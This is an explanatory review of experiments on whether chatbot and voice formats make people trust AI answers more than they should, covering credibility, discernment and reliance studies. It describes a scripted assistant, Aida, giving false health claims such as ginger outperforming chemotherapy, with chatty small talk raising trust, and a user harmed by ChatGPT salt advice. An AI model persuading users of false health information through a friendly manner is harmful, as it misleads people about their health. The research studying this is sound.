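# Does a conversational format make people trust AI answers more than they should?

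## What it would mean for dialogue to inflate trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in conversation. A person types a question in ordinary language, the program replies in full sentences, and the person can then ask a follow-up question, object or change the subject. The replies come from a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words. Many people now ask chatbots about things they used to look up in a search engine or an encyclopedia. They often ask about health, such as what a symptom might mean, whether to see a doctor about it, or what to eat.

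AI answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, mention a ChatGPT user who ended up in hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on eating less salt. A single case cannot show whether the conversational format contributed, because the same advice on a web page might have had the same result.

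Researchers have run experiments to test whether people believe an answer more, or act on it more readily, because it comes as part of a conversation, and whether this holds for wrong answers as well as right ones. The results need careful interpretation because the experiments rarely change only the format, and because "trust" refers to several different measurements.

### What changes along with the format

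When someone who used to read the encyclopedia article on appendicitis asks a chatbot about it instead, several things change. The chatbot writes its own answer, which is probably shorter than the article and closer to the question, and any errors in it will be different. The name on the text changes too, say from Wikipedia to ChatGPT, and people already have opinions about both. An article is static text, which appears on the screen all at once, while a chatbot typically has a dynamic display, in which the words appear gradually as if someone were typing. The reader can also reply to the chatbot.

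"Dialogue format" here means delivering an answer as turns in a conversation rather than as a page or a single message. Only the display and the chance to reply belong to the conversation itself. A dynamic display can exist without dialogue, as when someone watches a recording of ChatGPT typing and sees the words appear but takes no part.

Comparing chatbot users with search engine users changes all four features at once. If the chatbot users trust their answers more, they may simply have read better answers. Holding the words constant would fix this. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) did so in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, but their participants only watched or listened and could not reply.

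Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, gives an older reason to expect these features to matter separately. The model sorts the features of digital media that affect credibility into modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. In this model, a feature supplies a cue, the cue brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the rule of thumb shapes how good the information seems. The reader may or may not then weigh the content. The same feature can make information seem better or worse, depending on which rule it brings to mind. Sundar notes that people say they prefer interactive features in market surveys but tend to react badly to them in experiments.

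The chance to reply could easily inflate a reader's trust or help correct it. Readers may give extra credit to an answer that addresses their own question, but they can also raise any doubts with the assistant and see whether the answer holds up.

### Ratings and decisions

Experimenters measure several things that people ordinarily call trust. Perceived accuracy is how correct a person judges a particular answer to be. Credibility is broader. Anderl and colleagues, for example, measured it by asking how well the words "accurate", "trustworthy" and "believable" described each piece of information and combining the three scores.

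Trust, in the strict sense, is an attitude towards the source. The standard definition comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. How much people trust a source may differ from how much they believe what it has just told them. Participants in the study by Anderl and colleagues rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy kind of source, but found the encyclopedia's answers less credible than the same answers from a chatbot or voice assistant.

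Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it, and overreliance means adopting answers that are wrong. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour. Other factors also affect the steps along that chain, such as workload, lack of time or a person's confidence in their own judgement. Someone may be quite sure the chatbot is right that a doctor should look at a mole and never book the appointment, or may doubt its advice to wait until Monday but follow it because the surgery is closed.

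Kopka and colleagues measured this gap for health advice. Each of their 385 British participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care. They then saw advice from an OpenAI model and chose again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice. Within this group, the correlation between trust in the advice and switching to it was 0.35, which means that trust ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched. For an older, more general trust questionnaire, the correlation was 0.24. Participants filled in the questionnaires after their second choice, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Higher trust ratings for a chat are therefore not enough to show that people follow its advice.

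### The level of trust and the gap between right and wrong

A format can raise trust ratings with or without changing discernment, which is the gap between how people rate accurate answers and how they rate inaccurate ones. The numbers below are invented to illustrate both cases. They are average ratings on a 5-point scale for a set of answers, half of which are accurate.

| Format (invented ratings) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average | Discernment |
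|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Chat A | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Chat B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Suppose Chat A raises users' trust ratings by 0.3 for every answer. Its users trust all the answers more, but they can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Chat B raises the ratings by 0.2 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. This narrows the gap between them by 0.6, and its users lose more than half of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

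A test of discernment needs both correct and wrong answers. An experiment that used only correct answers would show a gain of 0.3 for Chat A and 0.2 for Chat B, so Chat B would look like the milder case when it is actually the more serious one. If the experiment used only wrong answers, a gain of 0.8 could reflect either general enthusiasm for the format or a specific failure to notice errors.

The effect of higher trust on decisions depends on how highly people must rate an answer before they act on it. Suppose a reader's ratings match the table and the reader acts on any answer rated above 3.5. With static text or Chat A, this reader follows the right answers and ignores the wrong ones, but with Chat B the reader follows both. If the threshold is 3.2 instead, the reader still ignores the wrong answers in static text but follows them in Chat A, which raises their rating to 3.3. So a format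 that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers can still produce overreliance if the wrong answers started just below the threshold.

A formula can separate the two effects. If an answer would be rated *E* as static text, its rating in a chat can be written as *kE* + *b*, where *b* is a bonus that every answer receives and *k* is how strongly the rating still responds to differences between the answers. Chat A has *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.3. Chat B has *k* = 0.4 and *b* = 2.6, because 0.4 × 4.0 + 2.6 = 4.2 and 0.4 × 3.0 + 2.6 = 3.8. Discernment in the chat is *k* times the gap between the answers' static-text ratings, so the bonus doesn't affect it.

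Real scales stop at 5, so if right answers already score 4.8, an increase of 0.3 cannot show up in full. An equal rise in trust for right and wrong answers will then look like a loss of discernment.

### Too much trust compared with what?

None of this settles whether the higher ratings are too high, since people can also trust too little. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Automation has a long record of both. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits.

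Suppose an encyclopedia is right 95% of the time, but its readers believe it is right 80% of the time. If a chatbot gives the same answers and raises that belief to 90%, its users have a more accurate view of how reliable the answers are. If the answers were right only 70% of the time, the same increase would make their view less accurate.

People plausibly trust some static text too little. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) cites a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a peer-reviewed database of the US National Cancer Institute, which found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases in both sources. Readers who distrust Wikipedia because anyone can edit it are probably too cautious, at least about cancer information.

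When people in an experiment rate a chat higher than a page with identical words, they may be trusting the page too little rather than the chat too much. The rating scale makes it harder to tell which, because nobody can say what score out of 5 a source with 95% accuracy should get. Discernment, the gap between people's ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers, is easier to judge. For a given set of answers, a wider gap is nearly always better, whatever the average rating, though an answer with two errors in an otherwise correct paragraph does deserve some credit.

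Calibrated trust is the corresponding ideal for a source rather than a single answer. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives a strict version for automated driving, in which trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do. A looser version is more practical for chatbots, in which trust should be higher where the assistant is more often right. This is separate from whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Someone can have calibrated trust without much discernment. Suppose a user knows that an assistant is good at anatomy and poor at drug doses. The user may be unable to spot which dose is wrong, but will know to check the doses.

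### Why a conversation might raise trust

Four ideas from psychology, philosophy and communication research often come up as explanations. All four predate current chatbots, and they make different predictions about wrong answers.

Processing fluency is how easy a message is to take in, and people treat ease as a sign of truth. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when the letters' colour stood out well, although colour has no bearing on geography. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repetition and rhyme have similar effects. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, 71 students judged statements they had encountered half an hour earlier to be true 59% of the time, although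 half of the statements were false and the students could not tell which.

Reber and Unkelbach partly defend the habit of judging fluent, or easy-to-process, statements to be true. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If true and false statements become equally easy to process once people have met them, the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those people meet. If that share is 90% and people accept 60% of fluent statements, they judge correctly in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, which beats guessing. If the share falls to half, their accuracy falls to 50%, and below half they do worse than guessing. The habit is also learned. In another experiment, after a training phase in which the easy-to-read statements were all false, participants came to judge hard-to-read statements true more often.

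Fluency should make chatbots follow the pattern of Chat A, raising trust in right and wrong answers by about the same amount, at least where readers can't check the facts themselves. This prediction applies only if the chat is easier to take in than the page, which is far from obvious when the words are the same and the reader has to wait for them to appear.

Social presence is the sense of dealing with an intelligent being. Short, Williams and Christie coined the term in 1976, in a study that had people rate media such as telephone and video links on scales like cold to warm and impersonal to personal. Later researchers extended it to machines. This sense doesn't depend on whether a particular answer is correct, so the simplest prediction is again an even rise for right and wrong answers. But Sundar allows that a rule of thumb may replace careful reading. In that case wrong answers gain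 more, because careful reading had kept their ratings down, and the result looks like Chat B.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave a different reason in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people who talk to each other normally treat the exchange as a joint effort and expect certain things of each other. One of these, the maxim of quality, is that speakers try to say what is true and avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Grice compares this to a cook who asks a helper for sugar and doesn't expect to get salt. Listeners rely on this expectation all the time. When a remark seems to break a rule, they look for an interpretation in which the speaker was still cooperating.

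Anderl and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's conversational manner may lead people to expect the truth from it, as they would from a human partner in conversation. If so, trust should rise most for wrong answers, because a reader who assumes the chatbot is truthful may take a contradiction for their own misunderstanding. A correct and coherent answer doesn't need that benefit of the doubt. The argument is weaker as a contrast between conversation and a page, because readers may expect the truth from both equally. Grice considered the idea that the duty to cooperate comes from joining in a shared task, like two people mending a car, and found that it fits letter writing poorly. That would favour a difference between talk and text. But he went on to look for a basis in the general aims of communication, such as giving and receiving information, which an encyclopedia shares. Reber and Unkelbach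 use Grice's maxim of quality to explain why most statements people meet are true, and take Wikipedia as an example.

The machine heuristic is a quick judgement based on beliefs about machines. Sundar introduced it to explain an experiment in which people read identical news stories and rated them higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. The reasoning is that a machine has no agenda of its own. The heuristic also includes unfavourable beliefs. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire for it from three surveys of 1,129 people in total, lists "expert", "efficient" and "fair" among the labels people attach to machines, but also "rigid" and "superfluous". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* describes a negative version, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements.

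The machine heuristic predicts more trust in factual answers, whether right or wrong, and possibly less trust where the question calls for human judgement. It depends on the source, so a static page labelled "written by AI" should trigger it as well as a chat does. Sundar expected the machine heuristic and social presence to alternate, since a human-like appearance weakens the impression of a neutral machine. For factual questions, a warmer and more human assistant should therefore gain credibility if social presence is at work, and lose some if people were trusting it as a machine.

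## The same text shown as a page, a chat or a spoken answer

To test these explanations, researchers have to keep the wording of an answer the same and change only its format. Anderl and colleagues did this in two experiments in 2023. They gave British participants short answers to general-knowledge questions as a Wikipedia page, a ChatGPT reply or speech from an Alexa smart speaker. They planted errors in half of the answers.

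### Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa

The first experiment used six questions, including what appendicitis is, how many people died when the Titanic sank and what to do if you meet a wolf. The researchers condensed Wikipedia articles and other reliable texts into short answers, then wrote a faulty version of each with two to four errors. Some errors were factual mistakes, and others were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing anything about the subject. For example, the faulty wolf answer recommended making loud noises to go unnoticed.

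Each participant got three accurate answers and three faulty ones, all in the same format, and rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In the Wikipedia group, 189 people read screenshots of doctored articles. Another 184 watched screen recordings in which a user asked ChatGPT the question and the answer appeared as if someone were typing it, and 183 watched videos of an Alexa speaker saying the answer aloud. The total of 556 excludes 44 people who admitted looking up the facts. The second experiment followed the same plan with 666 people and four of the six questions, but half of its participants saw versions without brand names or logos.

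Format affected the average ratings in both experiments. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, was 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. Errors in an answer had a larger effect, at 0.22 and 0.06. Both effects shrank by about the same proportion in the second experiment, perhaps because four ratings per person are a noisier measure than six.

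Alexa's answers scored higher than Wikipedia's in both experiments, but higher than ChatGPT's only in the first. When Anderl and colleagues planned the second experiment, they wrote that the smallest gap in the first was between Alexa and ChatGPT, at 0.31 standard deviations. If so, ChatGPT's lead over Wikipedia in the first experiment was at least 0.31 standard deviations, more than twice the effect that Reber and Schwarz found for easily legible colours.

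The researchers also compared discernment between the formats. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if discernment were equal in the two formats. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. In every significant case, the format named first had the lower discernment.

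| Comparison of discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa-style voice and static text | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Alexa-style voice and typed chat | 0.02 | 0.665 |
| Typed chat and static text | 0.212 | 0.029 |

According to the paper's abstract, people detected inaccuracies better when reading static text than when using either kind of conversational agent. Both experiments support this for the voice assistant, but only the second supports it for typed chat.

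The two results for typed chat contradict each other less than they seem to. P-values of 0.212 and 0.029 can easily come from the same underlying effect, and pooling them with equal weight gives about 0.015. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the first result led the researchers to predict the second. On the other hand, one of the questions they dropped asked how many bones the human body has, and people who watched ChatGPT or listened to Alexa had rated the faulty answer slightly above the correct one. Dropping that question should have made a loss of discernment harder to find, but the researchers still found one.

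So typed chat probably makes errors a little harder to notice. The differences in discernment between all three formats were small, with a partial eta squared of 0.03 and 0.02, and the evidence comes from six short texts. The credibility scale's internal consistency, which shows how well its three adjectives go together, was also 0.63, below the 0.70 researchers usually want.

### Logos and social presence

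*Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment* (Bayer, 2024) reported these findings in Wikipedia's community newspaper. However, Wikipedia's name did not explain the lower credibility. Average ratings were practically the same with and without brands (p = 0.973), and removing the brands did not significantly change the effect of format on credibility (p = 0.911) or discernment (p = 0.855).

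The experiment rules out the two brands as the cause, but people can recognize an encyclopedia page or a chatbot without a logo, so they may still have judged the answers by the kind of source. If they did, they weren't following their stated preference for encyclopedias, which they gave only after rating the answers.

To find out why the ratings were higher, Anderl and colleagues also asked participants after the last answer to rate processing fluency, social presence, their enjoyment and their mental effort. The numbers in brackets stand for the two experiments.

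| Average rating | Page (1) | Chat (1) | Voice (1) | Page (2) | Chat (2) | Voice (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency, 1 to 7 | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Social presence, 1 to 7 | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Enjoyment, 1 to 7 | 5.24 | 4.96 | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.99 | 4.32 |
| Mental effort, 0 to 100 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 77.5 |

Typed chat was no easier to take in than static text, so processing fluency can't explain its higher credibility. Voice was harder to take in than either, but people still believed it more. Enjoyment is also a weak explanation, because people enjoyed the chat more than the page only in the second experiment. The effort people reported didn't differ significantly between formats, which counts against the idea that they read a chat less carefully, though they may misjudge their own effort.

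Social presence was about one point higher for the chat than for the page, but the averages for both agents stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Most people evidently didn't feel that they were with an intelligent being, which is unsurprising because they were watching a recording of somebody else's chat.

The researchers then compared the page with the two agents combined, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The agents had more social presence, which was associated with higher credibility, and lower fluency, which was associated with lower credibility. These effects partly cancelled out, and the direct link between format and credibility remained about as strong as before. Social presence may be part of the explanation, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

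The analysis is also correlational, so finding the answers credible may have made people feel more warmly towards the assistant. Each person rated social presence only once, after all the answers, so the ratings can't show whether social presence raised the credibility of faulty answers more than that of accurate ones.

### A professor and a chatbot in the same chat window

Researchers can separate the effect of the display from that of the source by giving different sources the same display. *AI Talking Science*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, did this in its second experiment. The 1,059 participants, all in Germany, imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. They received information either from "ChatAI", described as an AI chatbot, or from "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", described as a scientist who answers questions online.

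About half of the participants saw the text appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators. The others saw it all at once, under headings. The content was equivalent in every version. Participants rated the credibility of the information and the trustworthiness and objectivity of the source on 7-point scales.

| Average rating | Static | Dynamic | Chatbot | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 4.94 | 5.37 | 4.96 | 5.38 |
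| Trustworthiness | 5.18 | 5.54 | 5.11 | 5.64 |
| Objectivity | 5.16 | 5.58 | 5.19 | 5.58 |

The dynamic display, in which the text appeared gradually, raised the credibility of the information by 0.43 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. Replacing the chatbot with a scientist raised it by about the same amount, 0.42 points.

The dynamic display raised perceived objectivity, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Like Sundar, they had reasoned that a more human feel would weaken the impression of a neutral machine. Perceived objectivity rose for the scientist as well as the chatbot, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.119), so the dynamic display probably doesn't work mainly through beliefs about machines.

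The researchers suggested that an immediate reply may seem more honest because it leaves little time to prepare something misleading. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. The objectivity result also adds less than it appears to, because the three ratings correlated with each other at 0.86 or more. Participants may have formed one general impression and reported it three times.

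All the information about the sunscreen was true, so the result is consistent with both Chat A and Chat B in the invented example. It also concerns only one topic, which participants considered fairly unimportant.

### Still pictures of a chat

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the look of a chat is enough to raise credibility. Each of the 606 English-speaking participants read four texts, about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. The texts appeared as still images in ChatGPT's layout, in Wikipedia's layout or as raw text without any branding. Half of what each person read came from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT had written the other half at about the same length.

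Layout made no difference. The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups (p = 0.853). For competence, which included accuracy, the medians ranged from 4.25 to 4.33 (p = 0.998). People in the three groups took about the same time to read the texts and did equally well on comprehension questions.

Participants found the texts ChatGPT had written clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, and read them faster, but did not trust them more. So even if a chat window has no effect, a real chatbot may still have an advantage in how it writes, which experiments that keep the wording the same deliberately exclude.

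The sample was large enough to make the lack of a layout effect informative. With about 200 people per layout, a comparison of two layouts would detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, the size that *AI Talking Science* found, about nine times in ten. The result still calls for caution because the ratings were already high, which left limited room for an increase. Participants also knew after the first text that comprehension questions would follow, so they had good reason to read closely. Huschens and colleagues checked ChatGPT's texts for factual mistakes and found no major ones, so their participants had practically no errors to miss.

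*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared true and false health texts presented as a conversation with a language model, an online article or a forum discussion. On average, participants found the texts no more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an article, which agrees with Huschens and colleagues. But they found the false texts significantly more credible in the conversation than in the article, which is close to the pattern of Chat B.

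The forum had the highest ratings overall, and false texts did better there too. This suggests that conversation can add credibility even without AI. But a forum also differs from an article in other ways, such as having answers that seem to come from ordinary people, who may have had the illness themselves.

### Spoken answers

The voice in a spoken answer could affect how credible it seems, and so could the lack of text to reread. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz ran two experiments on smart speakers, varying whether people heard or read the information and how accurate it was. Anderl and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people find information more credible when they hear it. Utz's explanation is that people in a conversation assume what they hear is true without asking for sources, and that inconsistencies are easier to find in text they can reread.

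The Alexa experiments changed both things at once, but *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) separated them. Its 2,165 American participants clicked a button to ask a simulated chatbot preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the reply on screen, and about half also heard a computer-generated voice read it aloud.

People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and its answers slightly more accurate. In the published model, the share of answers that a typical participant rates "completely accurate" rises from roughly 33% to 38% with the voice. The increase was about half as large for questions on medication. The voice didn't affect how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

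The effect on perceived accuracy is probably real, but it is less certain than the published figures suggest. The reported effect is 23 times its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. But that standard error is only about 0.004, while the one for the same comparison of the same people's risk ratings is 0.03. If the standard error for accuracy is also closer to 0.03, the effect is only about three times its standard error.

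A voice therefore seems to add a little credibility even when people can reread the answer. The experiment didn't compare accurate and faulty answers, so it's unknown whether a voice also makes errors harder to notice when the text is available. People could well have been worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones with Alexa mainly because they had no text to reread. A listener to the wolf answer, for example, has to remember the advice about loud noises long enough to notice that the reason given for it makes no sense.

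One small study, *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite ranking. Sixteen people asked health questions through a chat page, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made robot with a built-in speaker, all using GPT-4. The only significant difference was that people trusted information from text more than from the robot (p = 0.024), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons. Text and the smart speaker were practically level (p = 0.628), although the abstract reports that people trusted information from text more than from both other interfaces.

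The wording also varied, because the model wrote new answers each time and participants could ask follow-up questions. Nobody checked whether the answers were right. The study does report the participants' own reasons. Many said that they were used to reading about health, and that they could return to a text when they forgot something. One preferred reading because it was too easy to get distracted while listening.

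These results may differ from those of the Alexa experiments because each of the 16 people used all three interfaces and could compare them. Their ratings probably partly reflect their opinions of chat pages, speakers and robots. Participants in the Alexa experiments knew only one format when they rated the answers. When asked about sources in general, they also preferred a written one, the encyclopedia. People may prefer text when they think about formats but still judge a particular spoken answer leniently.

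### Typing, pacing and layout

Recordings and simulations of a typing chatbot raised average credibility, but still images of a chat did not. The typing animation is the most obvious explanation. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) tested it directly, though with an AI writing tool rather than factual answers. The 297 participants imagined that they were writing a story or a business text and watched an AI continue it. The continuation appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, backwards, or in random order. At 6,000 words a minute, a short sentence appears in less than a tenth of a second, so the fastest version was close to static text.

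Every participant saw every version, and the researchers assigned the texts to the speeds at random. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated the slow and medium versions as more human-like (0.75 and 0.78) than the fast one (0.53). They also rated the text of the medium version highest, at 0.96, compared with 0.89 for slow and 0.82 for fast. One participant enjoyed the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and therefore giving an accurate answer.

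Average trust was 0.81 for slow text, 0.85 for medium and 0.71 for fast, and these differences were not significant. Trust was clearly lower only when the text appeared backwards or in random order. The gap between medium and fast is about 0.15 standard deviations, less than half of the effect in the sunscreen experiment. Typing may therefore contribute a little to trust, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, unless it works differently for factual answers.

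A chatbot that types out its answer also controls the reader's pace. Someone with a full page can skim, jump back and compare two sentences. Someone watching a chatbot type has to wait for the text to appear, and a listener can't look back at all. If pacing hides errors, discernment should be best for the page, worst for the voice and in between for typed chat. Anderl and colleagues found roughly this order in their first experiment. They explain it by two separate influences, saying that reading helps people spot errors and the conversational style makes it harder, but forced pacing alone would explain the same order.

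This explanation fits the sunscreen experiment less well, because the dynamic display there raised ratings of accurate information. Perhaps people who had to wait for the text read more of it, while some who saw the static page skimmed it and chose a cautious rating in the middle of the scale. Neither explanation has had a proper test. An experimenter could compare all four combinations of layout and pace, including an encyclopedia page typed out gradually and a chat reply shown all at once, but none of these experiments did.

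Layout alone seems the least likely cause of extra trust. Huschens and colleagues isolated it best, and they found no effect for accurate texts. It may still have contributed to the results of *AI Talking Science*, where the static version had headings and the dynamic version looked like a chat. Headings make a text look more like a leaflet, and readers may be warier of a leaflet about sunscreen than of an answer to a question.

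### Watching a chat and having one

The participants who learned about the Titanic, sunscreen and the US Senate all watched, listened or read without interacting, so the lack of interaction can't explain why these experiments disagree. It does make the results harder to apply to people who use a chatbot themselves. Anderl and colleagues argue that their experiments, if anything, underestimate the effect, since real interaction should increase social presence. But a real user also chooses the question and may already know something about the subject. A user who wonders why shouting would keep a wolf from noticing them can ask, whereas participants watching a recording could only go on to the next topic.

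A small laboratory study gives an impression of real use, but it was much less controlled. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, asked 21 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, to look up answers to health questions with Google and with ChatGPT. Each participant did three searches with each tool, on questions such as how to lower one's heart rate, and could rephrase their questions and continue until they were satisfied. On a 5-point scale, they rated their trust in the information from ChatGPT at 4.05, against 3.77 for Google (p = 0.017), and their trust in ChatGPT itself at 3.58, against 3.31 for Google.

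These differences can't be attributed to the conversational format, because the two tools gave people different information. In interviews, participants complained about commercial content in Google's results and praised the clear structure of ChatGPT's answers. They also liked being able to describe a problem in a whole paragraph. Some commented on the chatbot's manner. One trusted an answer less when it sounded too confident, and another said that uncertain phrases such as "maybe" lowered trust.

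One participant had checked ChatGPT's references, found all of them wrong, and gave this as an important reason for not fully trusting it. Someone who only watches six recorded answers has no chance to learn this. Although participants trusted ChatGPT's information more, they weren't keener to use it. They rated their intention to search for health information with ChatGPT at 3.52, compared with 3.57 for Google.

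## A chatty chatbot that gives false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2026, Liao and Sundar had 477 American adults chat with a health assistant themselves, whereas most of the participants described so far watched, heard or read somebody else's chat. The assistant gave false information. Some people used a chatty version of it and others a plainer one. The researchers also tested whether a tool for checking the information would make people trust it less.

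### The assistant called Aida

The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. They told participants they were helping test a new health assistant. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), reported that the participants were 18 to 77 years old and believed that the assistant, Aida, ran on ChatGPT's technology. In fact, the researchers had written the whole dialogue in advance, and every participant got the same one.

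Each participant sent Aida one prompt from a set of samples, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an account written for Penn State, Sundar's university. Aida's replies contained false claims, which stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

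The chatty Aida greeted people, made small talk and referred back to details from the start of the chat. Its replies appeared letter by letter, as if it were typing. The plainer Aida did none of this. After the chat, participants rated how much they trusted Aida, how believable its answers were and how human or machine-like it seemed.

Before giving these ratings, participants also got either one of three versions of the checking tool or no tool. Combined with the two versions of Aida, these four conditions made eight groups of about 60 people each.

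### Seeming less like a machine

Liao and Sundar explain the chatty version's effect with the negative machine heuristic, which they define as the perception that machines, compared with humans, are mechanistic, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. The chatty Aida triggered this belief less. People who saw Aida as less mechanical trusted it more, even though its advice was false.

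Век reports that the chatty style did not lead people to see Aida as more accurate or objective, so the favourable half of the machine heuristic did not explain the effect. Losing a reason to doubt Aida was enough, even if people did not think the small talk made it better informed.

The experiment supports one of the two links in this kind of explanation much better than the other. The total effect of the chatty version on trust is *c* + *a* × *b*, where *a* is its effect on the negative belief, *b* is how much trust changes with each extra point of that belief, and *c* is the chatty version's effect on trust by all other routes. In an invented example, if the chatty version lowers the belief by half a point (*a* = −0.5) and each extra point of the belief goes with 0.4 points less trust (*b* = −0.4), the path through the belief adds 0.2 points of trust.

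Participants were randomly assigned to one version of Aida, so a difference in the negative belief between the two groups is an effect of the chatty version. The belief itself was not randomly assigned, so its link to trust is a correlation and, like the one between social presence and credibility in the Alexa experiments, could run the other way. Someone who found the claim about ginger absurd may have concluded that only a machine would tell a cancer patient such a thing. People who generally like chatbots may also rate them highly on both trust and human warmth. To test whether the belief affects trust, researchers would have to change the belief directly, for example by telling half of the participants that the assistant can recognize emotions.

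A path can also exist without an overall gain in trust. If some people find small talk from a health assistant irritating, *c* could be −0.2, which would cancel out the path in the invented example. Liao and Sundar's abstract describes higher trust through the negative belief. McVerry also reports an overall difference, with people who got the highly conversational version more likely to find the information credible. That difference could be small, because with 477 people split into two halves, a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance. Reber and Schwarz got an effect not much smaller than that by changing the colour of the letters.

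The researchers' explanation for the higher trust has also changed. In an earlier conference paper with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed it to social presence. In the journal version, they attribute it to the weaker negative belief about machines. The two explanations are closely related, since an assistant that seems more like a person will usually seem less like a machine. If people's ratings of the two are closely correlated, a questionnaire can hardly show which one matters. Chatty features led to more trust in both versions, and that finding deserves more confidence than either explanation.

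It is also a little odd that this belief would affect whether people accept a factual claim, since an assistant doesn't need to detect emotions to give a correct answer about whether ginger cures cancer. Perhaps people think giving health advice partly requires judgement and sympathy, so a cold adviser seems unsuited to it. In that case the effect should be weaker for questions such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Yet Anderl and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot as more credible on that sort of question.

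The chatty Aida did not seem more objective, even though it also typed gradually, which had raised perceived objectivity in the sunscreen experiment. Its small talk may have counteracted the effect of the typing.

If Liao and Sundar are right about the mechanism, the chatty version removes some of the doubts people start out with about a machine, rather than giving them an extra reason to trust it. This would be harmless, or even useful, if the assistant were nearly always right and people distrusted it only because it is a machine. In that case, the effect should also shrink as people get used to chatbots and stop thinking of them as mechanical, since they would have few such doubts even about a plain one.

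### Small talk, memory and typing

Both versions of Aida were chatbots that replied in turns. The experiment therefore tests whether small talk makes a chatbot more credible, and it can't show whether either version is more or less credible than a web page containing the same claims.

The chatty version also combined largely unrelated features, any of which could have produced the effect alone. Greetings and small talk change the tone, references to earlier details make the answer seem tailored to the person, and typing changes the display. Typing seems the least likely cause because it had little effect on trust in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but the time limit in Aida's chat may have made it matter more. If the eight seconds began when the typing did, people with the chatty version had less time to reread a finished claim and notice what was wrong with it.

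Sundar would probably not accept that tailoring is separate from dialogue. In Penn State's *Q&A*, an interview about trust in ChatGPT, Sundar calls conversationality the main difference between ChatGPT and Google or Wikipedia, and defines it as replies that depend on both the user's latest message and earlier ones. By this definition, an assistant that forgets the start of the chat is less conversational, so changing whether it refers back to earlier details is a fair way to vary conversationality.

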